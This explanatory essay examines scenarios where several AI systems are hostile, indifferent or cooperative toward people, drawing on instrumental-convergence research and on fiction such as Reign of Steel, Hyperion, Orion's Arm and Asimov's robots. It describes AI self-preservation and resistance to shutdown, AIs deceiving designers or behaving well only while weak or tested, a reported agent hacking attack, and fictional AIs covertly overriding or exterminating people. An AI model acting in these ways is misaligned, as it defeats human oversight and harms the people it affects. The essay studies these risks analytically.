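# Scenarios with several AI systems that are hostile, indifferent or cooperative toward people

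## Hostile, indifferent and cooperative AI: the basic terms

Scenarios with several AI systems imagine a future in which more than one powerful artificial intelligence (AI) exists and the systems differ over what to do with people. Novelists, game designers and researchers have written them. A minimal case has three AI systems of similar power on one planet. The hostile system wants people gone and would use resources to bring that about. The indifferent system has no preference about people, but it wants the land they live on, which is flat, close to water and good for computing centres. The cooperative system wants people to flourish. What happens to people depends on more than how many systems are on each side. The indifferent system may find that using the desert instead takes fewer resources. The hostile system may hold back while the other two could stop it, and the cooperative system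 may lack the means to protect everyone.

"Wants" is shorthand for the outcomes that a system's goals favour. It does not imply that the system has feelings. An AI system can pursue complex strategies whether or not it is conscious, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

A scenario is a course of events that follows from stated assumptions, and it can be internally consistent but very unlikely. A forecast attaches a probability, and usually a date, to an event. Rendall and colleagues report a forecast from a 2023 survey, in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also describe a scenario in which people fear losing control, an AI system expects people to shut it down, and each side has a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.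 They say that none of their scenarios is a foregone conclusion.

### Attitude and conduct

An AI system's attitude toward people is the weight that its goals give to human welfare. Suppose that a system ranks outcomes by a score:

U = V + w × H

H stands for human welfare, V for everything else the goals reward, such as mathematical proofs or an owner's profits, and w for the system's attitude toward people. A system is hostile if w is below zero, because a fall in human welfare then raises its score even if nothing else changes. It is indifferent if w is zero and cooperative if w is above zero. The formula reduces human welfare to one number and assumes that AI systems maximise a score, which some philosophers doubt. It is still useful for distinguishing things that ordinary language confuses.

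In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. This "orthogonality thesis" is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. Bostrom also guessed that a system that only calculates the decimals of pi would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models trained on vast amounts of human text, which came later, show a good grasp of morality. This weakens his guess somewhat, though a system can understand what people value and still give it no weight.

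Conduct is what a system does, and the same conduct can come from any of the three attitudes. Bostrom's pi calculator may find that the best way to get more decimals is to serve people well, perhaps because they own the computers. It will then look cooperative, but once it expects more decimals from destroying humanity than from working with it, its behaviour will change, although its goals have not. A system that works with people only because it benefits from doing so is a trading partner, and its w is zero or even negative. Hostile systems have a further reason to behave well while they are weak, because people could still switch them off. Rendall and colleagues note that a system with unwelcome goals gains by deceiving its designers, and that current frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt. Good results in a test that a system can recognise are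 therefore poor evidence about its w.

Misalignment covers more than a system's attitude toward people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects competing definitions. Some writers call a system misaligned when its goals are undesirable from a human point of view, others when a fault in its objectives produces unintended behaviour. By such definitions, nearly every system is a little misaligned. Thorstad's example is a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which could still be thoroughly cooperative.

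Thorstad suggests two stronger senses for arguments about catastrophe. "Catastrophic underweighting" means that a system treats some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. "Rapid swamping" means that it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss to people. In the notation above, underweighting is roughly a w that is too small, and swamping is a V that can grow past w × H. Both can occur even when w is above zero. Conversely, a system may do exactly what its owner intended and give nobody else any weight. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests, which may differ from humanity's.

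### Singletons, multipolar scenarios and factions

How much an AI's attitude toward people matters depends on how many agents have the power to act on their attitudes. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a single superintelligent machine could qualify. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom allows for good, bad and neutral singletons. He worries that a bad one would lack the ordinary correctives, because no rival state could overtake it, nobody could emigrate, and there would be no better-run society to copy.

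In a multipolar scenario, several agents hold power and none can dictate to the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a short AI Alignment Forum wiki entry by Raemon and Dakara, defines it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea. The case of the three AI systems starts out multipolar.

A faction is a set of AI systems that act together because of shared goals, a shared origin or a bargain. The number of machines can differ a good deal from the number of powers. Bostrom's singleton need not be one machine or even one organisation. He describes how a moral code could spread until everyone follows it, because followers favour each other and punish the rest, and says the result would count as a singleton if it coordinated the whole world. By the same reasoning, if the three AI systems concluded a treaty that none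 of them could break and no outsider could challenge, they would form a singleton. People would then live under the treaty's terms, and the three systems' attitudes would matter only as far as they had shaped those terms.

### Instrumental convergence

The main reason to think an indifferent AI could be harmful is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including improving themselves, protecting themselves, acquiring resources and keeping their goals from being changed. By a drive he meant a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

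Bostrom's version in *The Superintelligent Will* drops the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, he observes, yet most file them, because not filing gets in the way of nearly everything else. His reasoning runs the same way for each intermediate goal:

- An agent that still exists tomorrow can do more for its goal, so it has a reason to survive.
- An agent whose goal has changed will stop working for the present one, so it has a reason to guard its goals.
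- Better reasoning and better technology usually help, whatever the goal is.
- Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, so more of them is usually better.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep gathering resources. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, for example, could use more resources to check repeatedly that it has made 32, as long as checking doesn't require giving up anything it values.

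This gives an indifferent system a reason to harm people even if it bears them no ill will. People occupy land and use energy, and they might switch the system off. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared this to engineers on a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill without any malice toward the ants.

Thorstad, one of the philosophers who have recently challenged this argument, splits it into claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for catastrophe depends on a still stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. A weaker claim can be true while a stronger one is false, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would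 not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad also examines the best-known mathematical support, a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does at least as well by moving to where it has more options. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so the agent usually does at least as well by avoiding it. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep for ever. Dreamland has more options than anything outside it, so by the same theorem the agent usually does at least as well by entering and staying. Either real agents would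 do that, and the danger has an easy fix, or they would see through the trick, and counting options is a bad way to predict what they do.

The objection succeeds against the theorems, but Thorstad's case against the informal argument is weaker. Part of it rests on a conversation in which GPT-4o refused on moral grounds to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. Thorstad himself says GPT-4o is far from the best model, and a stated refusal is weak evidence of how a model would act. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing the August 2026 reports on a hacking attack by OpenAI's agents against the AI company Hugging Face. That attack falls far short of disempowering humanity, but it does show that a model can understand a rule and still break it.

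Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence claim and identifies limits to it. He measures power by the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. When one of two positions is clearly more powerful by this measure, an agent with randomly drawn goals is at least as likely to choose it as the other. Often neither is clearly more powerful, because a position that is strong for preventing a few terrible outcomes can be weak for securing a few excellent ones. Agents that find most outcomes acceptable want the first kind of power, and agents that find most outcomes worthless want the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown.

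The difficulty mostly disappears near absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal. Convergence is therefore most predictive for an AI system with a good chance of becoming a singleton. Tarsney thinks it may have relatively little predictive value in a multipolar world, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to seize it carries great risks. Bostrom had already conceded in 2012 that the presence of other powerful AI systems complicates the instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understood.

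### When an indifferent system leaves people alone

An example with invented numbers shows how indifference affects what an AI system does. A system with w = 0 needs one site for a computing centre. It can build in the desert, which costs 25 units more than building on good land, mainly for cables and cooling. Or it can remove the people who live on the good land and build there, accepting the fighting, the delay and the risk that a rival AI system steps in.

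| Situation | Cost of going around people | Cost of removing people | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can fight back | 25 | 40 | Builds in the desert |
| The system has grown much stronger | 25 | 10 | Removes people |
| It is stronger, but would lose 20 units of useful human work | 25 | 30 | Builds in the desert |

The system's goals are the same in every row. In the last row, people are safe as long as their work is worth more than 15 units to the system, and they would lose that safety if a machine did the work using fewer resources.

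The totals change if the system is hostile or cooperative. Suppose removing people destroys 200 units of human welfare. A hostile system with w = −0.05 counts this as a gain of 10, which reduces its net loss from removal in the first row from 40 to 30. This is still more than the 25 it would lose by building in the desert, so it builds there, and an observer could not tell it from the indifferent system. With w = −0.1, the loss from removal falls to 20 and the system attacks. In the second row, removing people saves 15 units, so even a cooperative system spares them only if w is above 0.075.

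The example generously assumes that the system needs only one site. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that plentiful energy elsewhere does not protect people, because a system can use that energy and the energy here too. Suppose a second computing centre on the inhabited land would be worth 60 units to the system. Even in the first row, where removing people takes 40 units, the system gains another 20 by clearing the land after building in the desert. People are safe from such a system only if removing them would take more than their land is worth to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, because a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules of energy in living matter.

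Their mathematical model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a separate score for each. The agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. They prove that if an indifferent agent can take resources from such a region without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan involves taking some. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose there.

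The theorem shows only that the agent takes something. The paper illustrates wholesale stripping with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit for energy, which permanently ruins it, and can use energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If the region where people live has weight zero, the agent burns essentially all of it, as long as enough 0s remain to flip elsewhere. If the weight is positive, the agent still sets the bits there to 1 or burns them, regardless of what the inhabitants prefer. Cooperative AI gives weight to the welfare of the people in a region, whereas this agent gives weight only to the state of the region itself.

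Benson-Tilsen and Soares built the model partly to answer writers who hold that powerful AI systems would trade with people or ignore them. The model predicts that an agent will trade for as long as trade gains it more than force would. It is less suited to multipolar scenarios because it follows a single agent and includes others only through the assumption that this agent can predict the results of its actions. A rival that would defend people makes it harder to remove them, but the model provides no way to calculate how much harder.

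### Exploitative use and three senses of coexistence

Sorting AI systems by w alone leaves out an important way people can fare badly. Thorstad quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person several kinds of tumour, because mass trials are the quickest route to a cure. Such a system does not aim to get rid of people, but it cannot bypass them because it needs them alive. This is exploitative use, which means keeping people alive as labour, material or test subjects without regard for their welfare.

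An AI system can exploit people whether w is zero or negative. Exploitation results from a separate quantity, the value of living people to the system's other goals. That value makes the system a trading partner when people can refuse and hold out for terms, but gives it a reason to capture them when they can't. A single line from hostile to cooperative cannot show this difference, and the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm uses two axes to classify its AI characters.

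At a minimum, "coexistence" means that people survive over the long run. They might be miserable, or comfortable but with no say in their own affairs. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer separates these outcomes by imagining that ants had somehow bound humans to the ants' interests and writing those humans' memoirs.

In two memoirs, humans protect ants that have no control over what happens to them. In the first, the humans have spread across many planets to guard the ants. They prevent new diseases, work on meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The anthill is sacred, and nobody may alter it. The ants are safe and well, but they do not know what a planet is. In the second, a council of humans long ago gave up asking the ants what they want, and now decides what they would want if they could understand physics.

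Control without safety is also possible. The humans of the opening memoir do only what ants can understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When an epidemic arrives, they have no idea what to do, and the colonies collapse. Elsewhere the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies, where some ants die before the humans can spear the anteaters. Conitzer sets aside whether anyone could build AI systems like these humans, so the memoirs don't estimate how likely such outcomes are. They show that people could keep some of survival, welfare and self-government while losing the rest, so a claim that people and AI systems "coexist" is incomplete unless it specifies which of the three people keep.

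### Five inputs

Every scenario with several AI systems rests on five assumptions, stated or unstated, and changing any one of them can reverse the outcome for people.

1. The attitude of each faction, in size as well as sign. The hostile systems with w = −0.05 and w = −0.1 in the example above behaved quite differently in the same situation.
2. The relative power of the factions and of people. Power sets the cost of removing people, and on Tarsney's account it also decides how far instrumental convergence predicts anything.
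3. What people are worth to each faction, alive or gone. They may be useful as workers, customers or test subjects, they may be in the way, or they may be dangerous because they could shut a system down or build another.
4. Whether the parties can enforce agreements. The system that wants the land could promise to stay neutral in return for a share of it, but a promise that nobody can check is worth little. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that AI systems might solve this by adopting the keeping of their promises as a final goal and letting others verify the change. People cannot rewrite their own goals in that way, so AI systems might be able to bind themselves to one another and still have no guarantee that people would keep their side.
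5. Whether new AI systems can enter. An agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others from catching up, as Bostrom noted in his paper on singletons. If nobody can close the door, a balance among three AI systems lasts only until a fourth arrives, with an attitude of its own.

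## AI factions in fiction

Some of the most detailed scenarios with rival AI systems come from fiction, including the role-playing setting *GURPS Reign of Steel*, Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, the online setting Orion's Arm and the authorised sequels to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* books. The writers had to decide what divides the AI systems, what each faction wants from people, why no faction has won, and whether people survive and, if so, how they live. Their answers show what a writer has to assume for several factions and some people to survive alongside each other, but they are not evidence of what real systems would do.

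### Reign of Steel: one planet, eighteen owners

David Pulver's *Reign of Steel* (1997) is a setting for GURPS, a general rule system for role-playing games. The publisher's summary, Steve Jackson Games' *GURPS Reign of Steel*, opens in 2047, after humanity has lost a war against AI systems. The AIs have killed most people, and they hunt the survivors or work them to death in labour camps.

The backstory begins in 2031, when a supercomputer at a biotechnology firm in Manila becomes self-aware and names itself Overmind. It concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years. To survive, it decides to hasten the collapse and control how it happens. Overmind breaks into other supercomputers around the world, wakes about a dozen of them and gives each a region to look after. Together they release engineered diseases. They also pretend to discover cures for some of the milder ones,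 which persuades their owners to give them more resources, and they use these to make deadlier diseases. As workers and soldiers die, people build automated factories and weapons to replace them. Two-thirds of humanity is dead by the winter of 2033. Open war begins the next spring and lasts until about 2037, when about 40 million people are left.

Overmind first acts to preserve itself, one of Omohundro's drives, so an indifferent AI could have started the same war. By 2047, though, Overmind hates people and wants them dead for its own satisfaction, which makes it hostile in the strict sense.

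During the war, each of the other AI systems runs its own region and develops its own way of dealing with the people there. They share an enemy until the war ends, then disagree about whether to exterminate or enslave the remaining people and what to do with the planet's resources. By 2047 there are eighteen "Zoneminds", each named after its city or location. They are grouped below by how they treat people.

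| Treatment of people | Zoneminds | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exterminating | Berlin, Caracas, Manila (Overmind), Mexico City, Tokyo, Zaire | 6 |
| Exploiting | Beijing, Brisbane, Denver, Moscow, New Delhi, Paris, Tel Aviv, Vancouver | 8 |
| Ignoring | London | 1 |
| Protecting | Washington | 1 |
| No clear policy | Luna, Orbital | 2 |

The placements of Caracas and Moscow are debatable. Caracas breeds intelligent animals to replace humanity, which implies that it plans to get rid of people, though perhaps not at once. Its best result so far is a humanoid jaguar. Moscow uses human agents to help it collect whatever survives in libraries and museums, which is mild compared with what its neighbours do. Exploitation is still the largest group if Moscow is moved out of it.

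The exploiting Zoneminds mostly pursue projects unrelated to people. Beijing is preparing to move itself into a starship and leave the solar system, and needs factory workers. Paris searches for alien signals and has slaves build its radio telescopes. New Delhi turns people into servant species for colonising other planets, and Brisbane experiments on people. Denver uses brain tissue as a cheap control system for robots. Tel Aviv sends out robots dressed as angels to persuade its slaves that their suffering is a test of faith.

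These people are alive because they are useful, which gives them little security. The setting also makes their usefulness doubtful. The Zoneminds expand their automated factories exponentially between 2037 and 2042, and it is hard to see why machines that can do that would keep feeding, guarding and preaching to human labourers. Brisbane and Denver have better reasons than the rest to keep people alive, since they experiment on them.

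The Zoneminds that want to exterminate humanity agree on little else. Mexico City wants to destroy all organic life and has turned its zone into a poisoned desert. Berlin wants to kill people but keep the rest of nature intact, so it is developing swarms of tiny robots that can do this without damaging the landscape. They would still be enemies once humanity was gone, because Mexico City would destroy the forests Berlin wants to keep. A shared attitude toward people is therefore not enough to make AI systems a faction. Zaire also wants everyone dead, but its motive may be fear of people more than any wish to see them suffer. It is so paranoid that it destroyed its own backup computer.

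London comes closest to the indifferent system of the first section. It has claimed the major cities and keeps people away from its facilities, but otherwise leaves them alone as long as they don't bother it. The British Isles therefore still have an organised human nation. The only other one is the Washington Protectorate, the remnant of the United States. Its citizens believe they are holding out against the machines with the help of a tame supercomputer. The other Zoneminds call the place Zone Washington and regard the supercomputer as another Zonemind. Many of the surviving people live in these two zones, and those in the Protectorate are safe and believe they govern themselves.

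Manila, London and Berlin arranged a settlement, the Manila Protocols, which makes the borders permanent and gives each zone to a single AI, with six new systems to run the disputed territories. The Protocols also set rules for trade and resource use, and forbid anyone to create further AI systems. Under this partition, the Zoneminds do not need to agree about people, because each can do as it likes with those inside its own borders. The ban on new systems protects the partition, because a Zonemind that could manufacture allies would soon outnumber the others.

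Tokyo broke the ban and created four lesser AI systems. They rebelled and now help the human resistance in Japan because they want the zone for themselves. Tokyo has to keep this secret because asking its neighbours for help would mean admitting the breach. Moscow is also secretly trying to take back part of the Russian Far East, which Vancouver seized during the war and was allowed to keep under the Protocols.

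In 2042 a nanotechnology experiment by Brisbane devastated New Zealand and threatened to spread. The Zoneminds argued about who should pay for containing it, which led to an amendment called the Brisbane Accord that forbids activities whose effects might cross a border. Partition had worked on the assumption that activities in one zone would not affect the others. Some Zoneminds signed the Accord grudgingly, others think it is too weak, and the disagreement has grown into covert war.

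Some Zoneminds secretly help resistance fighters in rival zones to hurt each other, though they have no reason to want the resistance to win. Several suspect each other of running VIRUS, a mysterious organisation that supplies the resistance worldwide. This help has slowed the extermination but not stopped it. The population falls from about 40 million at the end of the war to 31 million in 2047, a loss of roughly 2.5 percent a year, which would halve it about every 27 years. In a later rules update, Steve Jackson Games ranks disease as the second-biggest killer in this world, and Manila still sells new diseases to other zones at very low prices.

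One AI outside the system, Tranquillity, has decided to ally with humanity. It ran the American moonbase, refused to join Overmind and survived a nuclear attack that the others thought had destroyed it. Since then it has watched the Zoneminds keep Luna, the weakest of them, poor and dependent, and it expects them to treat it no better.

### Hyperion: three views of a useful species

In Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), people live on more than 200 planets under a government called the Hegemony. Most of the planets are connected by farcasters, portals that let people step from one world to another. The farcasters come from the TechnoCore, a civilisation of AI systems that once served people, broke away and then offered to return as an ally. The Core also advises the government. Most citizens see this as a good bargain between two peoples.

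The Core has three factions. Johnny, an AI with a cloned human body and a reconstruction of the poet John Keats's personality, explains them after he and a private detective, Brawne Lamia, break into the Core's records. *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa* (Ahonen, 2022), a Finnish thesis on AI in science fiction, summarises the scene. The Stables believe in some degree of symbiosis with humanity. The Volatiles consider people a threat and recommend destroying them. The Ultimates want only to build an "Ultimate Intelligence", a kind of machine god, and care about humanity's survival only as far as it affects that project.

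The TechnoCore's factions disagree about whether the Core still benefits from its relationship with people. In the second novel, an AI called Ummon tells Lamia that the Core enslaved people with devices they could neither build nor understand, and that the Volatiles want to end the symbiosis by cutting out "the parasite". *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine* (Auramo, 2013) quotes this speech for its comparison of the Core with European colonists in America. Shmoop's study guide *The TechnoCore* instead treats the factions as cooperative, hostile and indifferent, with the Stables liking people, the Volatiles disliking them and the Ultimates not caring either way. The novels give this reading less support than it may seem, because "symbiosis" means living together in close dependence and doesn't imply affection.

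The Stables might defend the symbiosis because they are fond of people or only because they need them. Johnny's summary and Ummon's speech don't settle which is true, though their wording fits need better than fondness. If the Stables only need people, they are trading partners, and their support will last only as long as they need people.

The Volatiles' reason is also practical. They want people gone because people are dangerous. All three factions could give human welfare a weight of zero and still disagree as they do. Suppose living people bring the Core benefits worth 30 units. A faction that puts the danger from them at 20 will want to keep them, and a faction that puts it at 40 will want them dead. A third, which counts only progress on one project, will change sides whenever the project's needs change. Ahonen finds a chilling indifference throughout Johnny's account, in which opinions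 in the Core range from disregarding people to actively destroying them.

Nobody can bargain a truly hostile AI out of wanting people harmed, but a Volatile might change its mind if people became less dangerous. A Stable might also change its mind if the Core found a replacement for whatever it gets from people.

The Core's record doesn't suggest much goodwill. The Consul, a diplomat and one of the main characters, learns that parts of the Core and members of the early Hegemony government planned the supposed accident that swallowed the Earth. Since then, an unspoken policy has wiped out any species that might become a competitor. Auramo points out that the Hegemony destroys native life on the planets it annexes while the Core prepares to do the same to the Hegemony. Humans are no more united than the Core, which pushes the Hegemony into war against the Ousters, people who live in deep space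 without Core technology. Otero i Besolí (2024) chose to study *Hyperion* in *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words* because it sets so many human factions, with different ideas of what people should become, against one another.

Ahonen notes that the Ultimates hold the balance of power because they stand between two groups that want opposite things. The Core's forecasts unsettle this balance. The Core can predict nearly everything people will do, but not what will happen on the planet Hyperion. Every future it sees contains an interstellar war, which the Ultimates cite as a reason to speed up their project. In the possible future that Auramo describes, the Ultimate Intelligence reigns and humanity is almost extinct, so the Ultimates, though indifferent to people, would leave them about as badly off as the Volatiles would.

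The war begins when the Core invades the Hegemony with what appear to be Ouster fleets. Meina Gladstone, the head of the Hegemony government, discovers that the Core exists inside the farcaster network and orders the network's destruction. Humanity survives, but its planets lose contact with each other, many descend into chaos, and rioters kill Gladstone. The Core also survives. In the later novels, set almost three centuries afterwards, it works in secret with the Catholic Church, which by then rules most human worlds.

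Before the war, people in the Hegemony had long lives, elections and every comfort, but they did not know who was deciding what they could become. Ahonen describes the Core's influence as paralysing, and the Consul believes that only the Ousters had gone on developing. Despite the elections, people's say in their own affairs was largely an illusion, rather like that of the citizens of Washington in *Reign of Steel*.

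### Orion's Arm: expulsion and a map of attitudes

Volunteers have spent more than two decades writing Orion's Arm, a shared future history that covers thousands of years. In its entry *Ahuman (A-human) AIs, The*, many early AI systems become convinced that humans have no further part to play in the development of minds. AI systems that side with people then struggle against two groups that do not. The "ahumans" see people as a threat and want to build an AI empire in the solar system, where they would tame, pacify or eliminate humans. The "solipsists" want to escape human control and spend their time in virtual worlds of their own.

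Most of the struggle was secret. Ahumans and solipsists hid aboard space probes, some of which they had persuaded people to build, and tried several times to take over the databanks of Earth and other worlds. The pro-human side finally drove them out of the solar system. They fled in hastily built ships between the years 300 and 500 of the setting's calendar, which starts with the first Moon landing, and most settled around nearby red dwarf stars.

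The article explains why the losing AIs had no use for people. It doesn't explain why the winning AIs sided with people, although everything that happens to humanity afterwards depends on that.

Expelling opponents is an easier way to end such a war than destroying them all. The pro-human AI systems only needed to make the solar system safe, and the solipsists mainly wanted to leave anyway. The ahumans had wanted the solar system for themselves, so for them expulsion was a defeat. In exile, the two groups distrusted each other as much as they distrusted people and the pro-human AI systems, and many colonies destroyed themselves or one another. However, ahuman machines around Alpha Centauri have become friendlier over the last few thousand years, and a colony at Fomalhaut joined the main civilisation.

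*Political Science of Higher Toposophic Minds*, which goes back to a 2001 article by Anders Sandberg, is written as a textbook entry from inside the fictional world of Orion's Arm. It places the very powerful AI systems of the setting's later period on two axes according to how they deal with minds of roughly human level. The "attitude" axis runs from benevolence to hostility, and the "activity" axis measures how much effort the systems put into dealing with those minds.

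| Group | Position | Conduct toward people |
|---|---|---|
| Patrons | Benevolent, active | Run near-utopias for them and take part in their lives |
| Stewards | Benevolent, passive | Protect them from outside dangers and mostly leave them to themselves |
| Solipsists | Hostile, passive | Offer no help, and may build straight through them |
| Ahumans | Hostile, active | Purge or absorb those who enter their territory |

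The model has no separate category for indifference and classes it as passive hostility, because it uses a different test for each end of a single axis. Benevolent systems have shown respect or care for lesser minds, while hostile ones endanger those minds' life and health. A Solipsist that flattens a settlement to build something larger is therefore hostile, even if it never noticed the people there. The article compares this indifference to how industrial societies treat plants and animals, which they ignore, use or destroy as convenient.

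The two-axis scheme is reasonable for a traveller who needs to know where it is safe to land, but it is less useful for predicting what an AI will do when circumstances change. For example, it would put two quite different systems in the passive, hostile corner: one that gives people no weight, and one that wants them dead but is too weak or too busy to act. Both leave a remote village alone today. If both became a hundred times more powerful, the first would still leave the village alone unless it found a use for the site, while the second would destroy it.

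Even the Ahumans, the most feared group, may not be strictly hostile. In their territories, automatic defences treat people roughly as a body treats an infection. According to the article, they have made relatively little effort to harm anyone outside, although a few incidents have killed billions of people. It also says that charitable observers call their behaviour pest control. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare but guarded its territory carefully would behave in much the same way.

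The benevolent half is similarly ambiguous. Patrons look after enormous numbers of people, but this takes a negligible fraction of their resources and attention. Some of the people in their care call it love, and others suspect they are being kept like garden plants. Even very slight concern for people would be enough to explain the Patrons' behaviour. If looking after a whole civilisation took one millionth of what a Patron had, the Patron would do it even if it valued that civilisation at only two millionths of everything else it cared about. Concern that slight would not protect people if looking after them ever took a much larger share of a Patron's resources.

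Stewards give people more political and economic power than Patrons do, but their territories are slightly more dangerous. Orion's Arm is therefore the only one of the four settings where people can choose, at least in principle, between more safety and more control over their own lives, though either way they depend on a protector whose reasons they cannot check.

### Robots who disagree about protecting people

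The robots in Asimov's stories obey Three Laws. The First forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. All such robots are built to be cooperative, so they cannot split over whether to protect people, but in the later books they split over what protection means.

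In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four great computers called Machines manage the economies of Earth's four regions and seem to be making small mistakes. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the mistakes are deliberate. The Machines are doing minor harm to people who want to get rid of them, because they judge that humanity as a whole is better off with the Machines in charge. They don't form factions, since they all reason in the same way. In Asimov's *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Giskard and Daneel turn the same idea into a "Zeroth Law", which ranks above the Three Laws of Robotics and forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Giskard then allows the Earth to become slowly radioactive, because he expects this to push people to settle the galaxy. He cannot be sure that he is right, and the strain destroys his brain.

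After Asimov's death, his estate authorised three further novels: Gregory Benford's *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Greg Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998) and David Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999). In these books, many robots never accepted the Zeroth Law. The Giskardians, led by Daneel, follow it, while the Calvinians, named after Susan Calvin, keep to the original three laws. The two sides fought a civil war, and thousands of years later both still operate in secret in a galactic empire whose people have largely forgotten that robots exist.

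Two factions that both cooperate with people can still make opposite decisions. In a hypothetical case, a plan would kill 1,000 people now and have a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million. The plan would save 10,000 lives on average, so a Giskardian who simply counts lives would carry it out. A Calvinian would refuse, because the First Law forbids killing some people to save others. If the chance of preventing the disaster were 0.05 percent, the Giskardian would also refuse, because the plan would save only 500 lives on average, fewer than the 1,000 it would kill.

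For this decision, then, only the Giskardian needs a good forecast. This is partly why Daneel is so interested in Hari Seldon, the mathematician who invents psychohistory, a science for predicting the behaviour of very large populations. If a robot may sacrifice individuals for humanity's future, its safety depends on how accurately it predicts that future. Giskard's breakdown shows that Asimov had seen this problem.

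In the notation of the first section, both factions have a w above zero, but they define H differently. For the Giskardians, H is the long-run condition of the species. For the Calvinians, it is closer to a list of individuals, none of whom they may harm. This difference is enough to start a war between them, but a formula that reduces human welfare to one number hides it.

The Calvinians' stricter rule also puts them at a disadvantage, because they cannot harm people who stand between them and Daneel. A Giskardian could in principle decide that humanity's interest required such harm. The need for secrecy restrains both sides, since an open war would reveal the robots to the whole empire. It would also endanger people whom both sides exist to protect.

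People in this setting do well by most measures, living on millions of worlds with no threat of extermination. But Daneel has steered their history for about twenty thousand years, sometimes by altering minds directly, and he plans eventually to merge humanity into a single galactic mind. Almost nobody knows about it, and he doesn't ask for consent. The council in Conitzer's ant memoirs governs similarly. The Calvinians would give people more say, since the Second Law requires them to obey orders and they recognise no higher law about humanity that could override it. They could still overrule anyone whose choices put a person in danger, and a robot that takes the First Law's "through inaction" clause seriously could find danger almost everywhere.

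### Assumptions the four settings share

Each of the four worlds treats its factions as lasting. The Stables, Volatiles and Ultimates have been arguing for centuries and the robots for thousands of years, and the Zoneminds each keep the philosophy they formed during the war. AI factions might be less stable than this, because a system could copy itself, edit its goals or merge with a rival. In *Colossus*, an American and a Soviet defence computer join forces soon after they make contact. The four settings mostly leave out such changes or treat them as scandalous. Denver hides the fact that it repaired itself with human brain tissue, because the other Zoneminds might consider it tainted. Orion's Arm goes furthest in letting factions change, but the changes take thousands of years, so in all four worlds people who deal with a faction have time to learn what it stands for.

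The leading factions are also roughly equal, or at least too strong to destroy easily. *Reign of Steel* gives the fullest explanation for this. A ban on new AI systems stops any Zonemind from multiplying, and Luna, a weak one, can't catch up because Orbital would like to help it but doesn't dare to. In Orion's Arm, the pro-human side is strong enough to drive its enemies out, but they can still build ships and escape. None of the four explains why an early lead would not grow. Overmind in *Reign of Steel* had such a lead because it woke the others, but by 2047 it has no special authority over them. If it had woken no one, or had made sure that its offspring could not disobey, there would have been one Zonemind, and everyone would be dead. An author also has reason enough to avoid a contest decided at the start, because it makes a poor novel or game.

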